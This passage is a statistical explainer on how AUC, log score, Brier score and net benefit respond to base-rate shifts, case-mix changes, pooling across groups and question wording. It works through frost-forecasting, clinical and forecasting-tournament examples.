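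Averaging the loss only over thresholds between 1.66% and 3% changed which model ranked best. Flores and colleagues had trained a second version of XGBoost to do well at a threshold of 2%. Its overall log score of 0.193 was the worst of the four models, and its AUC of 0.591 was below that of both logistic regressions. But within this range, its average loss was 0.0123, against 0.0153 for each of the others. A doctor who chose by AUC or by the full log score would have picked a worse model for this decision.

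Ranking measures make more sense when only some cases can be acted on. Suppose 50 of a town's 100 roads will freeze tonight, and Carl and Dora give the roads the same forecasts they gave the nights. The town salts the roads in order, starting with the one forecast as most likely to freeze. If it has enough salt for 50 roads, it would cover 42 of the freezing roads using Carl's forecasts and 35 using Dora's. If it doesn't know how much salt it will have, and every amount is equally likely, it would cover an average of 67% of the freezing roads using Carl's forecasts and 66% using Dora's. Carl, who has the higher AUC, is the better choice in both cases.

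But if there is only enough salt for 20 roads, all 20 of Dora's choices would freeze, compared with about 17 of Carl's. She is the better choice whenever there is salt for 29 roads or fewer. Someone who wants the top few cases from a long list should therefore count the events each forecaster ranks there. Flores and colleagues add that a ranking is enough only if more people would benefit than there are places. If the town has salt for 80 roads and only 50 will freeze, it also needs to know how far down the ranking to keep salting.

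The best general argument for AUC is that recalibration can fix bad probabilities but not a bad ranking. Flach and Matsubara show in *On classification, ranking, and probability estimation* that if the ROC curve has no dents, replacing each forecast with the observed frequency leaves the AUC unchanged and improves the Brier score. It also improves the log score. A developer choosing between unfinished models might therefore prefer the overconfident Carl, whose AUC is 0.84, to the calibrated forecaster, whose AUC is 0.70.

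That argument works only if someone will recalibrate the forecasts and has enough past cases to do it well. If so, the developer can also recalibrate both models on one set of cases and compare their log scores on another. This comparison scores the probabilities people will use, and it can show when a model with a lower AUC is still the better choice. Recalibration would improve Carl's overconfident forecasts, but Dora would still have a better log score.

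## What a change in base rate does to each measure

Carl and Dora forecast the same nights, so the base rate was the same for both. A change in base rate can change a forecaster's log score even if she reads the evidence the same way. Whether it also changes her AUC depends on why the base rate changed.

### Loss on events and loss on non-events

Let L1 be the average log penalty over the cases that happened and L0 the average over those that didn't. A share b of the cases are events, so

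log score = b × L1 + (1 − b) × L0

This holds for any record, because it only splits the penalties into two groups. In the five-case record, L1 is 0.555 and L0 is 0.511, and 0.6 × 0.555 + 0.4 × 0.511 gives the earlier 0.538.

The formula becomes useful when b changes but L1 and L0 don't. This happens under label shift, where events still look like events and non-events like non-events, and only their proportions change. If the forecaster responds to the same evidence with the same probabilities, then

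change in log score = (L1 − L0) × change in b

The log score therefore changes linearly with the base rate, from L0 when none of the events happen to L1 when all of them do. People who forecast rare events mostly give low probabilities, which incur a small penalty when the event doesn't happen and a large one when it does. Their L1 is therefore larger than their L0, and their log scores get worse as events become more common.

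The expected AUC stays where it was, because neither group has changed except in size.

Prati and Johari (2026) prove in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that label shift leaves a score of probability forecasts unchanged exactly when the score depends only on how the forecasts are distributed among events and among non-events. L1 and L0 each meet this condition. The Brier score and the log score do not, because both are weighted averages of a loss on events and a loss on non-events. In one of the paper's examples, the Brier loss is 0.125 on events and 0.4 on non-events. Doubling the number of events improves the Brier score from 0.263 to 0.217, while the AUC stays at 0.5.

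### One signal at three base rates

Emma forecasts frost by looking at the sky at dusk. The sky is clear before 80% of frosty nights and before 20% of frost-free ones. If we pair random frosty nights with random frost-free ones, then in 64% of pairs only the frosty night had a clear sky, and in 32% the two skies looked the same. AUC counts each tie as half, so hers is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

In Emma's town there is frost on 10% of nights. Out of 1,000 nights, 100 are frosty, and 80 of those follow a clear sky. So do 180 of the 900 frost-free nights. After a clear sky, the chance of frost is 80 in 260, or 30.8%, and after a cloudy one it is 20 in 740, or 2.7%. Emma gives these two forecasts, which are calibrated. Her losses are

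L1 = 0.8 × (−ln 0.308) + 0.2 × (−ln 0.027) = 1.665

L0 = 0.2 × (−ln 0.692) + 0.8 × (−ln 0.973) = 0.095

and her log score is 0.1 × 1.665 + 0.9 × 0.095 = 0.252.

Now suppose she uses the same two forecasts in colder towns, where a clear sky still precedes 80% of frosty nights and 20% of the others. The table compares her with a forecaster who sees the same sky but readjusts the probabilities to each town's base rate:

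| Base rate | Emma's log score | Readjusting forecaster's log score | Base-rate forecast's log score | AUC of Emma and the readjusting forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.325 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.566 | 0.447 | 0.611 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.880 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.80 |

Emma's log score more than triples between the first town and the last. Once frost occurs on more than about 35% of nights, she scores worse than someone who always forecasts the base rate, but her AUC does not show this.

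The readjusting forecaster says 63% or 10% in the second town and 80% or 20% in the third. These forecasts are calibrated in every town, yet the log score nearly doubles, from 0.252 in the first town to 0.500 in the third, because outcomes are harder to predict when frost is neither rare nor common. Emma's score rose by 0.628. Anyone relying on this signal would have had a rise of 0.248, and the other 0.380 came from miscalibration, which she could have avoided.

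The log score can also improve while the forecasts become less useful. In a town with frost on 1% of nights, Emma scores 0.111, less than half her score at home, but a constant forecast of 1% would do better, scoring 0.056. She still forecasts 30.8% after a clear sky, although frost follows only about 4% of clear skies there.

### When the ranking reverses

Finn sees the same sky as Emma and always says 80% when it is clear and 20% when it is cloudy. His L1 and L0 are both 0.500, so he scores 0.500 at every base rate. That is worse than Emma's 0.252 in her town but better than her 0.880 in the town with frost on half of all nights. Neither forecaster changes method between the towns, and both have an AUC of 0.80 in each.

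Two forecasters can change places like this only if one has the lower loss on events and the other has the lower loss on non-events. If A is better on non-events and B is better on events, their scores are equal at

b = (B's L0 − A's L0) ÷ [(B's L0 − A's L0) + (A's L1 − B's L1)]

For Emma and Finn this is 0.405 ÷ (0.405 + 1.165), or about 26%. Emma has the better log score below that base rate, and Finn does above it. A forecaster with a lower loss on both groups would have the better log score at every base rate, as long as label shift held and nobody changed their forecasts.

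Emma's probabilities are the right ones at a base rate of 10%, and Finn's are the right ones at 50%, so the reversal correctly shows that people in the two towns should prefer different forecasters. It doesn't show that one forecaster knows more about frost than the other.

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) argue in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* that the Brier score can pick the wrong medical test for this kind of reason. In their example, 20% of patients have a dangerous but easily treated condition, such as cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Missing it is far worse than treating someone unnecessarily, so a doctor might treat anyone whose risk is above 5%.

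Net benefit measures how useful a test is to this doctor. It is the share of all patients she rightly treats, minus a penalty for the share she wrongly treats. At a threshold of 5%, one missed case is as bad as 19 unnecessary treatments, so the penalty is 1/19 of the share wrongly treated.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Brier score | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific test | 50% | 95% | 0.725 | 0.117 | 0.098 |
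| Sensitive test | 95% | 50% | 0.725 | 0.139 | 0.169 |
| Treat everyone | 100% | 0% | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.158 |
| Treat nobody | 0% | 100% | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0 |

The Brier scores in the first two rows use calibrated probabilities, so the forecast for a patient who tests positive is the share of positive patients who are ill. The specific test has the better Brier score because most patients are healthy and it rarely gives a false positive. It also has the better log score, at 0.393 compared with 0.418 for the sensitive test. The sensitive test has the higher net benefit, and even treating everyone has a higher net benefit than using the specific test. The two tests have the same AUC.

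In a second example, 70% of patients are ill and unnecessary treatment is very harmful. A test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity now has a lower, and so better, Brier score (0.109) than a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity (0.121). Net benefit at a threshold of 80% again gives the opposite ranking, with 0.39 for the more sensitive test and 0.44 for the more specific one.

Assel and colleagues changed the tests as well as the prevalence, so neither example shows the ranking of a single pair of tests reversing. Their first pair would reverse if only the prevalence changed. Each test's sensitivity equals the other's specificity, so at a prevalence of 80% the two tests would swap both their Brier scores and their log scores, with the ranking reversing at 50%.

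The examples show that the Brier score can mislead a doctor who has a particular threshold in mind. Its dependence on prevalence isn't necessarily a fault, though, because net benefit depends on prevalence too. With the first pair of tests and a 5% threshold, the specific test has the higher net benefit whenever fewer than 5% of patients are ill. This makes sense, because the sensitive test would lead the doctor to treat half of a population in which almost everyone is healthy. The Brier score misleads in the first example because it weights all thresholds equally, and most of them are irrelevant to a doctor who treats at 5%.

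*On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) similarly distinguishes how close predictions are to patients' true risks, which the Brier score measures, from how useful they are in the clinic. It cites the tests paper among others.

Hoessly's warning is stronger for comparisons between populations, though, because the population can affect the Brier score much more than the quality of the model does. Suppose a patient's true risk is 10%. A model that says 20% adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score. If the true risk rises to 20% and the model correctly says 20%, the expected score gets worse by 0.07. In Hoessly's simulations, perfect predictions of who smokes, with a base rate of 26%, had a median Brier score of 0.168. Predictions of osteoporosis that were 10 percentage points too high scored better, at 0.064, because only 7% of people had the disease.

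### Chance changes in a small sample

The base rate in a record can change when nothing in the world has. Over 100 nights at home, Emma should expect ten frosts, but about one such stretch in eight has five or fewer, or 15 or more. If the frosts in each stretch are typical ones, her score is:

| Frosts in 100 nights | Emma's log score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.174 |
| 10 | 0.252 |
| 15 | 0.331 |

Her actual score also depends on which frosts and which mild nights occur. Its standard deviation over 100 nights is 0.058, and the number of frosts accounts for about two-thirds of the variance. An improvement from 0.33 one winter to 0.25 the next could easily be luck.

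Chance can also affect a ranking. In a town with frost on 20% of nights, Emma's expected score is 0.409, better than Finn's 0.500. But 19% of 50-night records will have at least 13 frosty nights, enough to bring the record's base rate to the 26% at which Finn catches up. An unusually frosty record favours Finn even though both forecasters are scored on the same nights.

Hoessly simulated perfect predictions for samples of different sizes. In 95% of the simulations, the Brier score for smoking was between 0.145 and 0.191 with 300 people, and between 0.156 and 0.181 with 1,000. In three other settings with 300 people, perfect predictions scored worse than the base-rate forecast 2% to 6% of the time. Samples this small are common in medicine: in a review of clinical prediction models that Hoessly cites, a quarter of the samples had about 350 people or fewer.

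The number of events doesn't change AUC on average, but AUC varies more from sample to sample when there are few events. For Emma, the standard deviation of the AUC over 100 nights is 0.04 if 50 of them are frosty and 0.067 if 10 are. With only one frost it would be 0.2, because her AUC would depend almost entirely on whether the sky was clear that evening.

### When the mix of cases changes

The base rate can also change through case-mix shift, in which the mix of cases changes but the chance for each kind of case stays the same. Suppose a clinic sees low-risk patients, who have a 10% chance of a heart attack, and high-risk patients, who have a 50% chance. A doctor can tell them apart and gives each patient the correct probability. If more low-risk patients start coming, a smaller share of the clinic's patients will have heart attacks, but the doctor's probabilities will still be correct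 for both kinds of patient.

| Share of patients at low risk | Base rate | Log score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 0.656 | 0.572 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.509 | 0.738 |
| 90% | 14% | 0.362 | 0.650 |

The doctor is perfectly calibrated in every row and uses the same information about each patient. When the share of low-risk patients rises from 50% to 90%, her log score improves and her AUC gets worse. A hospital that tracked only one of these measures would conclude that her forecasting had improved or worsened, depending on which measure it used.

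The AUC falls because patients' risks are now more alike. In the evenly mixed clinic, forecasts tie in 40% of the pairs of one patient with a heart attack and one without. When 90% of patients are at low risk, forecasts tie in 63% of the pairs, and the AUC counts a tie as only half a point.

The formula with L1 and L0 still holds within each row, but the losses have changed. As the share of low-risk patients rises from 50% to 90%, L1 rises from 0.961 to 1.728, because most heart attacks now happen to patients the doctor gave a 10% chance. L0 falls from 0.315 to 0.140. If we had assumed label shift and kept the old losses, we would have predicted a log score of 0.406 instead of the actual 0.362.

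Equal base rates don't make two samples comparable either. A third clinic might have only patients with a 30% risk. It would have the same base rate as the evenly mixed clinic, but perfectly accurate forecasts there would have a log score of 0.611 and an AUC of 0.5. In Hoessly's example, half of the people in each of two populations have the event. Predictions with errors of up to 20 percentage points had a median Brier score of 0.179 in the population where true risks were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Perfect predictions scored worse, at 0.200, in the population where true risks were bunched nearer 50%.

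### Telling the two shifts apart

We can usually tell which shift has occurred by comparing forecasts and outcomes in the two samples. Provided that the forecaster hasn't changed her method, the signs are:

| | Label shift | Case-mix shift |
|---|---|---|
| How often the event happens at each forecast | Changes | Stays the same |
| Hit rate and false alarm rate at a fixed threshold | Stay the same | Usually change |
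| L1 and L0 | Stay the same | Usually change |
| AUC | Stays the same | Usually changes |

When Emma moves from the town with a 10% frost rate to the one with a 30% rate, frost follows 63% of her 30.8% forecasts and 10% of her 2.7% forecasts. At a threshold of 20%, her hit rate stays at 80% and her false alarm rate stays at 20%. In the clinic, when the share of low-risk patients rises from half to nine-tenths, patients given a 10% chance of a heart attack still have one 10% of the time, but the doctor's hit rate at the same threshold falls from 83% to 36%.

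Label shift also multiplies the odds of the event by the same factor at every forecast. For Emma's move, the factor is 3.86, the odds of frost in the new town divided by the odds in the old one. If the odds had tripled after clear skies and stayed the same after cloudy ones, label shift alone could not explain the change.

The forecasts alone can't show which kind of shift has occurred, because their mix changes under both. Emma forecasts a 30.8% chance of frost on 26% of nights at home and on half of nights in the coldest town. Without the outcomes, we couldn't tell whether frost had become more common or clear evenings had become more frequent, with the same chance of frost after each clear evening.

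Whether the predictors cause the outcome or the outcome causes the predictors can suggest which shift to expect. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) uses "case-mix" for both kinds of shift and separates prognosis from diagnosis. In prognosis, a doctor predicts an outcome from its causes, such as a heart attack from age and blood pressure. If hospitals differ in their patients' ages and blood pressures, discrimination should change between them, but calibration should carry over. In diagnosis, the doctor infers a disease from the symptoms it causes. If hospitals differ in how common the disease is, calibration should change and discrimination should carry over.

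*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) also assumes label shift for diagnosis, on the grounds that a disease tends to produce the same symptoms wherever it occurs. The assumption can fail when a hospital receives only severe cases, because its patients will have different symptoms from a village clinic's patients with the same disease. A test that works well on severe cases may have a lower AUC at the clinic.

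The link between the evidence and the outcome can also change, which Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026) call concept shift in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*. For example, a clear sky might be weaker evidence near the coast. They split real datasets by region, age or hospital group, and caution that such splits generally produce more than one kind of shift. They couldn't verify, for instance, that the same risk factors meant the same thing for American and European heart patients.

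Formal tests can help when the samples are large. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) introduces DetectShift, which tests separately for changes in the outcome's frequency, in the features, and in the relationship between them. Label shift also changes the features, so a significant change in the features doesn't by itself indicate case-mix shift, and the results need to be interpreted together.

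### Experiments that vary the base rate

Prati and Johari changed the base rate without changing the model. They trained a logistic regression to predict which emotions listeners would hear in music clips, then tested it on 178 new clips. For the label "amazed-surprised", 28% of the test clips were events. They removed non-events at random, in steps, until the base rate reached 81%, and repeated the removal ten times at each step.

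The average AUC for the label moved by only 0.025 over the whole range, but at a base rate of 80% the AUC's standard deviation across the ten repetitions was 0.054, because only about a dozen non-events were left. The Brier loss was 0.32 on events and 0.07 on non-events. Given these losses, the label's Brier score should rise from about 0.14 at the original base rate to 0.27 at 81%. As Prati and Johari point out, the score keeps getting worse because more of its weight moves to the events, which the model predicts badly. The uncertainty of the outcome can't explain this rise, because b(1 − b) peaks at a base rate of 50% and then falls.

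The experiment also shows that it is hard to change only one base rate. Each clip could be labeled with several of six emotions, so removing clips for one label changed the samples for the others. In a separate check, the AUCs of two other labels fell from 0.63 to 0.55 and from 0.91 to 0.84.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, avoid the problem by copying cases. They drew artificial scores for 100 events and 100 non-events, then included each non-event 99 times, which lowered the base rate from 50% to 1%. The AUC stayed at 0.866 because copying every non-event equally leaves the share of correctly ordered pairs unchanged. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how often real populations differ only by label shift.

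Their results also show why a stable AUC can be falsely reassuring. They calculated precision, the share of alarms that are correct, for a test with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Precision is 89% at a base rate of 50%, but less than 1% at a base rate of one in 1,000. The test separates events from non-events equally well at both base rates, but at the lower one, someone who has to investigate every alarm will spend nearly all her time on false ones.

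Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, ranked five machine-learning models and a random guesser by AUC and many other measures on 156 datasets with base rates from 8% to 83%. The original data covered 6,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, about 45% of whom reoffended. To vary the base rate, Li repeatedly replaced 30 people from one group, reoffenders or non-reoffenders, with duplicates of 30 randomly chosen people from the other.

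AUC gave the most stable rankings. For the five real models, the variance of a model's rank across the datasets ranged from 0.11 to 0.42 under AUC, from 0.53 to 0.93 under accuracy, and from 0.98 to 3.73 under the hit rate at a threshold of 50%.

However, we can learn little from these results about a fixed set of forecasts. At the lowest base rate, the hit rate fell almost to zero. Under label shift, that couldn't happen to a model that kept its old forecasts, so Li must have retrained the models for each base rate. The retrained models behaved like the readjusting frost forecaster, who never goes above 50% in the town where frost is rare and so has a hit rate of zero at that threshold. Li also added the repeats before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the same person could appear in both, which may have inflated some models' scores more than others'.

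The study didn't include the log score or the Brier score. Even if it had, stable rankings alone would not have made AUC the better measure. Emma and Finn always tie on AUC, so their ranking is perfectly stable, but a town that used AUC to choose between them might well get the wrong forecaster.

### Models that predict whether they are right

Researchers now often test how well a language model can predict whether its own answers are correct. The model gives an answer and a probability that the answer is correct, so the base rate is the model's accuracy. Two models can therefore have different base rates on the same questions, whereas two people who forecast frost for the same nights always have the same base rate.

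In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025), the 1.7-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model Qwen3 got 48% of a set of maths problems right and the 4-billion-parameter version got 71%, excluding questions each declined to answer. If each version always gave its overall accuracy as the probability that any given answer was right, the smaller would have a log score of 0.693 and the larger 0.598. The larger would look better at judging its answers, even though giving every answer the same probability does not separate right answers from wrong ones. For this reason, the study reports Brier scores relative to a base-rate forecast.

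AUC doesn't make comparisons between stronger and weaker models safe. A stronger model correctly answers some questions that the weaker one got wrong, so its right and wrong answers can differ from the weaker model's in kind as well as number. If its remaining mistakes are subtle, its AUC could be lower even though it is more accurate.

*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) compares six models that assign a probability to each answer, on about 1,270 questions. JEV 1.13 had the best AUC, 0.901 against 0.895 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions, but Luna had the better Brier score, 0.071 against 0.074. The 95% intervals for the two AUCs overlap almost completely, so the difference in AUC could be due to chance. Even a clear gap would be hard to interpret, because each model's scores depend on which questions it got right.

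AUC can be impossible to estimate for very accurate models. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested models on questions from Spanish specialty-training exams and reported an AUC only for those with at least five right and five wrong answers. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made too few mistakes to get one. The log score has no such minimum, but at high accuracy it depends mostly on how often the model is right. A model that is right 98% of the time and always forecasts 98% scores 0.098. A model that is right 70% of the time, with a signal of its own correctness as good as Emma's signal of frost, can do no better than 0.447.

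## Pooling questions whose base rates differ

Base rates can differ within a sample as well as between samples. A weather service may average its scores over deserts and rainforests, and a forecasting tournament may ask about both elections and earthquakes. In such a mixed sample, a forecaster who knows only which group each case belongs to can look skilful.

### Two islands and no meteorologists

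Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet that is all ocean except for two small islands. Nobody there can predict the weather from one day to the next. The daily maximum temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of +α on one island and −α on the other, and a standard deviation of 1 on both. The event being forecast is a daily maximum above zero.

Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days for each value of α. For each island's daily forecast, they drew 100 temperatures at random from that island's bell curve and used the share above zero as the forecast probability. The draws were unrelated to the day's actual temperature, so the forecasts had no skill on either island. But when Hamill and Juras pooled the islands, the AUC was above 0.5 and the Brier skill score was above zero, and both rose as the difference between the two climates grew.

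We can get almost the same results by hand if the forecaster simply states each island's long-run frequency. With equally many days from each island, the pooled base rate is 50%, and the skill scores below use that as the reference:

| α | Event frequency on the two islands | Pooled AUC | Brier skill score | Log skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 69% and 31% | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
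| 1 | 84% and 16% | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 98% and 2% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Within each island, the AUC is 0.5 in every row because the forecast never changes. The pooled AUC is higher because it also includes pairs of days from different islands. When α is 1, about 71% of the pairs match an event on the warm island with a non-event on the cold one, and the forecaster ranks all of these correctly. The skill scores rise because a constant forecast of 50% is a poor reference for either island. Measured against each island's own base rate, the forecaster's skill is zero.

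The row for α = 1 has the same forecasts and frequencies as Carl's record of frosts, so the pooled measures are the same for both, even though Carl knows something about each night and the islander knows only where he is.

Pooling also inflates the scores of skilled forecasters. If the base rates are far enough apart, good and mediocre forecasts both look nearly perfect, so it is hard to tell whether a new model is better.

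### Scoring within groups

As a remedy, Hamill and Juras propose calculating the AUC or skill score separately for each group, then averaging the results, weighting each group by its number of cases. On the islands, this gives an AUC of 0.5 and a skill of zero.

They also suggest choosing an event that is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) takes this approach and sets thresholds from each weather station's own climate, so the cutoff for the coldest 5% of days differs between Helsinki and Madrid. But this may not answer the original question. A gardener wants to know whether it will freeze, not whether the night will be unusually cold for the area.

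A third method pools the cases but uses each group's own base rate as the reference. This also gives the islanders zero skill, but groups with more uncertain outcomes count for more. In slides on the same work, Hamill and Juras give an example in which a forecaster says 5% for rain in two places and both stay dry. Rain falls on 5% of days in one place and 25% in the other. The Brier skill scores are 0 and 0.96, which average 0.48. But if we add up the forecaster's penalties and the reference penalties separately before dividing, the skill is 0.92, because the wetter place supplies almost all of the reference penalty.

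Pooling can change the score of real forecasts considerably. Hamill and Juras examined US forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day, covering January and February from 1979 to 2003. They used the equitable threat score, which measures a yes-or-no forecast's hits after allowing for those expected by chance. The score was about 0.42 when they put all locations in one table, but only about 0.28 when they sorted the locations into six groups by how often it rained that much and averaged the groups' scores.

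Scoring within groups gives noisy results when the groups are small, and a group with no events has no AUC. If we estimate a group's base rate from the same few cases we are scoring, the reference will fit them too well and the forecaster will look worse than she is. Hamill and Juras recommend first testing any method on base-rate forecasts to confirm that it gives them zero skill.

Medical statisticians have a similar remedy, an adjusted AUC that averages the AUCs within groups, such as age groups, weighting each by the group's share of the patients with the disease. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez, 2018) describes this measure and shows that the pooled AUC can be lower than the average as well as higher.

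The pooled AUC can be lower than the AUC within each group if the test reads on a different scale in each. Suppose a test gives 5 for sick patients and 3 for healthy ones at one clinic, but 9 and 7 at another, where the machine reads higher. The test separates sick from healthy patients perfectly at both clinics. But if the clinics have equal numbers of patients and half at each are sick, the pooled AUC is only 0.75, because the first clinic's sick patients score below the second's healthy ones.

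*Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) simulates a test that is equally accurate at two centres but gives higher readings at one. The pooled ROC curve overstates the test's accuracy when 36% of patients are sick at the centre with lower readings and 83% at the other, and understates it when half are sick at both.

### Simpson's paradox

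The conference abstract *Overestimating Forecast Skill Through Improper Application of Verification Metrics* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) calls the islanders' false skill an example of Simpson's paradox. *Spurious skill?* (Harbord, 2015) more carefully distinguishes Simpson's paradox from non-collapsibility, which is the current name for a pooled measure differing from the measures within groups. Statisticians have known about non-collapsibility since at least 1903. Simpson's paradox is the more extreme case in which pooling reverses the direction of a result.

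Pooling can reverse which forecaster has the higher AUC. Suppose frost occurs on 84% of nights in one town and 16% in another, and we pool equally many nights from each. Finn still looks only at the sky, which is clear before 80% of frosty nights and 20% of frost-free nights in both towns, so the towns differ only by label shift. Gail ignores the sky and forecasts each town's usual frequency of frost.

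| | AUC in each town | Pooled AUC | Log score in each town | Pooled log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finn | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Gail | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.440 | 0.440 |

Finn ranks the nights better than Gail in both towns, yet Gail has the better pooled AUC. The log score can't reverse like this when both forecasters answer the same questions. It is an average over cases, so a forecaster with the better log score in every group also has the better one overall. (Gail leads on log score in both towns because Finn's 80% and 20% are badly calibrated in each.)

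If forecasters choose their own questions, the log score can reverse their ranking too. Suppose Ann scores 0.65 on even-odds questions and 0.15 on questions about rare events, while Bob scores 0.69 and 0.20. Ann's score is better (lower) on both kinds. But if nine-tenths of her questions have even odds and nine-tenths of his are about rare events, her overall score is 0.600, which is worse than his 0.249.

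### When knowing the base rate is a skill

The Hamill and Juras slides address the objection that pooling only sets a different reference, and that the scores are correct relative to it. Their answer is that people will draw the wrong conclusions from such scores, because the differences in climate are a hidden variable that should have been a predictor.

The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because the right reference depends on what the user already knows. A national depot dividing salt between Gail's two towns needs to know which is colder, so her forecasts would help. Each town's council already knows its own climate and would learn nothing from her.

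*ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) reports a real example from the Murchison goldfields. Gold deposits there tend to lie near geological faults, and ranking the land by distance to the nearest fault gives an AUC of 0.89 over the whole survey area. Within 20 km of a fault the AUC is 0.79, and within 5 km it is 0.66. The AUC is higher over the whole area because the survey extends to 129 km from a fault, while no known deposit is more than 18 km from one, so many of the comparisons are between a deposit and land much farther from a fault. The 0.89 is relevant to a company deciding where in the region to explore, while the lower figures are more relevant to one that already holds land near a fault.

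When group membership helps predict the outcome, Janes and colleagues suggest treating it as a predictor and asking how much the new information adds. In the two frost towns, knowing only the town gives an AUC of 0.84 and a log score of 0.440. Combining the town and the sky correctly would give an AUC of 0.92 and a log score of 0.333, so the sky raises the AUC by 0.08 and lowers the log score by 0.107.

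In forecasting tournaments, finding the base rate is often part of the work. Forecasters aren't given a table of how often ceasefires last six months, and choosing which past ceasefires to count takes judgement. It makes sense to credit them for this when comparing them with each other. But if the question is whether a forecaster adds anything to a table of past frequencies, the table should be the reference.

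### How wording changes the AUC

Tournament organizers also choose which outcome to call "yes". "Will the minister still be in office on 1 June?" and "Will the minister have left office by 1 June?" are the same question with the answers reversed. A forecaster who says 90% to one should say 10% to the other. Her log score will be the same whichever version is used, but her AUC may change because it depends on how her forecast for this question ranks against her forecasts for others.

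Suppose a forecaster says 90% on each of 100 questions, and 90 of the events happen. She is calibrated but has no discrimination. Now suppose the organizer had negated 50 of the questions, including 45 that resolved "yes" as originally worded. She would have said 10% on those 50.

| | Original wording | Half the questions negated |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that resolve "yes" | 90 | 50 |
| Her log score | 0.325 | 0.325 |
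| Base-rate forecast's log score | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| Her log skill score | 0 | 0.53 |
| Her AUC | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The new wording doesn't change how much she knows. It adds 0.368 to both the uncertainty term of her log score and her discrimination, so the two changes cancel.

Rewording questions can also lower a forecaster's AUC and change which forecaster has the higher one. Carl says either 84% or 16% for frost and has an AUC of 0.84, against Dora's 0.82. If the organizer instead asked "Will the night be frost-free?" whenever Carl thought frost unlikely, he would say 84% every time and his AUC would fall to 0.5. Dora's AUC would stay at 0.82 if the nights she is certain about are unrelated to Carl's forecasts and mistakes.

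An AUC is therefore hard to interpret unless "yes" means the same kind of thing in every question. It does in a set of frost questions, but usually not in a mixture of questions about elections, share prices and epidemics.

Merkle and Hartman (2018) faced this problem in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, with data from a tournament organized by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. They wanted to split Brier scores into calibration and discrimination, but the split depended on the arbitrary order of the answers to each question. Coding every question by whether the status quo changes partly solves this. It works for questions about wars and resignations, but not for questions such as which range a stock index will end up in.

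Their solution was to shuffle the answers to each question at random, split the score, and average the results over 100 shuffles. With yes-or-no questions, shuffling negates about half of them and so moves the base rate towards 50%. Merkle and Hartman applied the method to four forecasting systems that had each answered the same 76 questions, with daily updates. Their Brier scores add up the squared errors for all the answers, as Brier's original did:

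| | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.353 | 0.198 | 0.607 |
| System 2 | 0.320 | 0.149 | 0.597 |
| System 3 | 0.333 | 0.138 | 0.573 |
| System 4 | 0.349 | 0.136 | 0.553 |

System 1 had the best discrimination but the worst Brier score, because its probabilities were the least accurate. System 4 had the best calibration and the weakest discrimination.

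Shuffling makes the results independent of the wording, but it doesn't remove the credit for knowing base rates. The forecaster who says 90% to everything would still appear to discriminate well. Shuffling can also hide a bias towards "yes". Suppose a forecaster says 60% on half of her questions and 40% on the others, and the events happen 50% and 30% of the time, so her forecasts are all 10 points too high. After shuffling, half of her 60% forecasts are original ones, which come true 50% of the time, and half are negated 40% forecasts, which come true 70% of the time. Overall, 60% come true, so she looks perfectly calibrated. Merkle and Hartman acknowledge that their method changes what calibration and discrimination mean.

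### Even odds and rare events

Mixing questions also affects how much each kind counts towards the total. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% on all the others. Another says 5% for every rare event but improves her Brier score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15, which she could do by saying 82% or 18% and being calibrated. In a large set of questions with these proportions, the scores would be:

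| | Brier score | Log score | Pooled AUC | Average of the two groups' AUCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only the base rates | 0.149 | 0.446 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Perfect on rare events | 0.125 | 0.347 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Better on even-odds questions | 0.099 | 0.338 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

The forecaster who is perfect on rare events loses on all three pooled measures, and her total Brier score does not show that she was perfect on half of the questions. She comes first only if we calculate AUC separately for each group and average the results.

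Her gain is small because the rare events were already easy to score well on. For someone who forecasts only the base rates, the rare events account for 16% of the total Brier penalty and 22% of the total log penalty, so perfect forecasts of them can't reduce either total by more than that. The log score gives them more weight than the Brier score does, which almost closes the gap between the two skilled forecasters.

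Paleka and colleagues also claim that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% chances from 60% chances. With equal numbers of each kind of question, this is true under the Brier score only if the rare events have a base rate below about 1%, and under the log score only if it is below about 0.3%.

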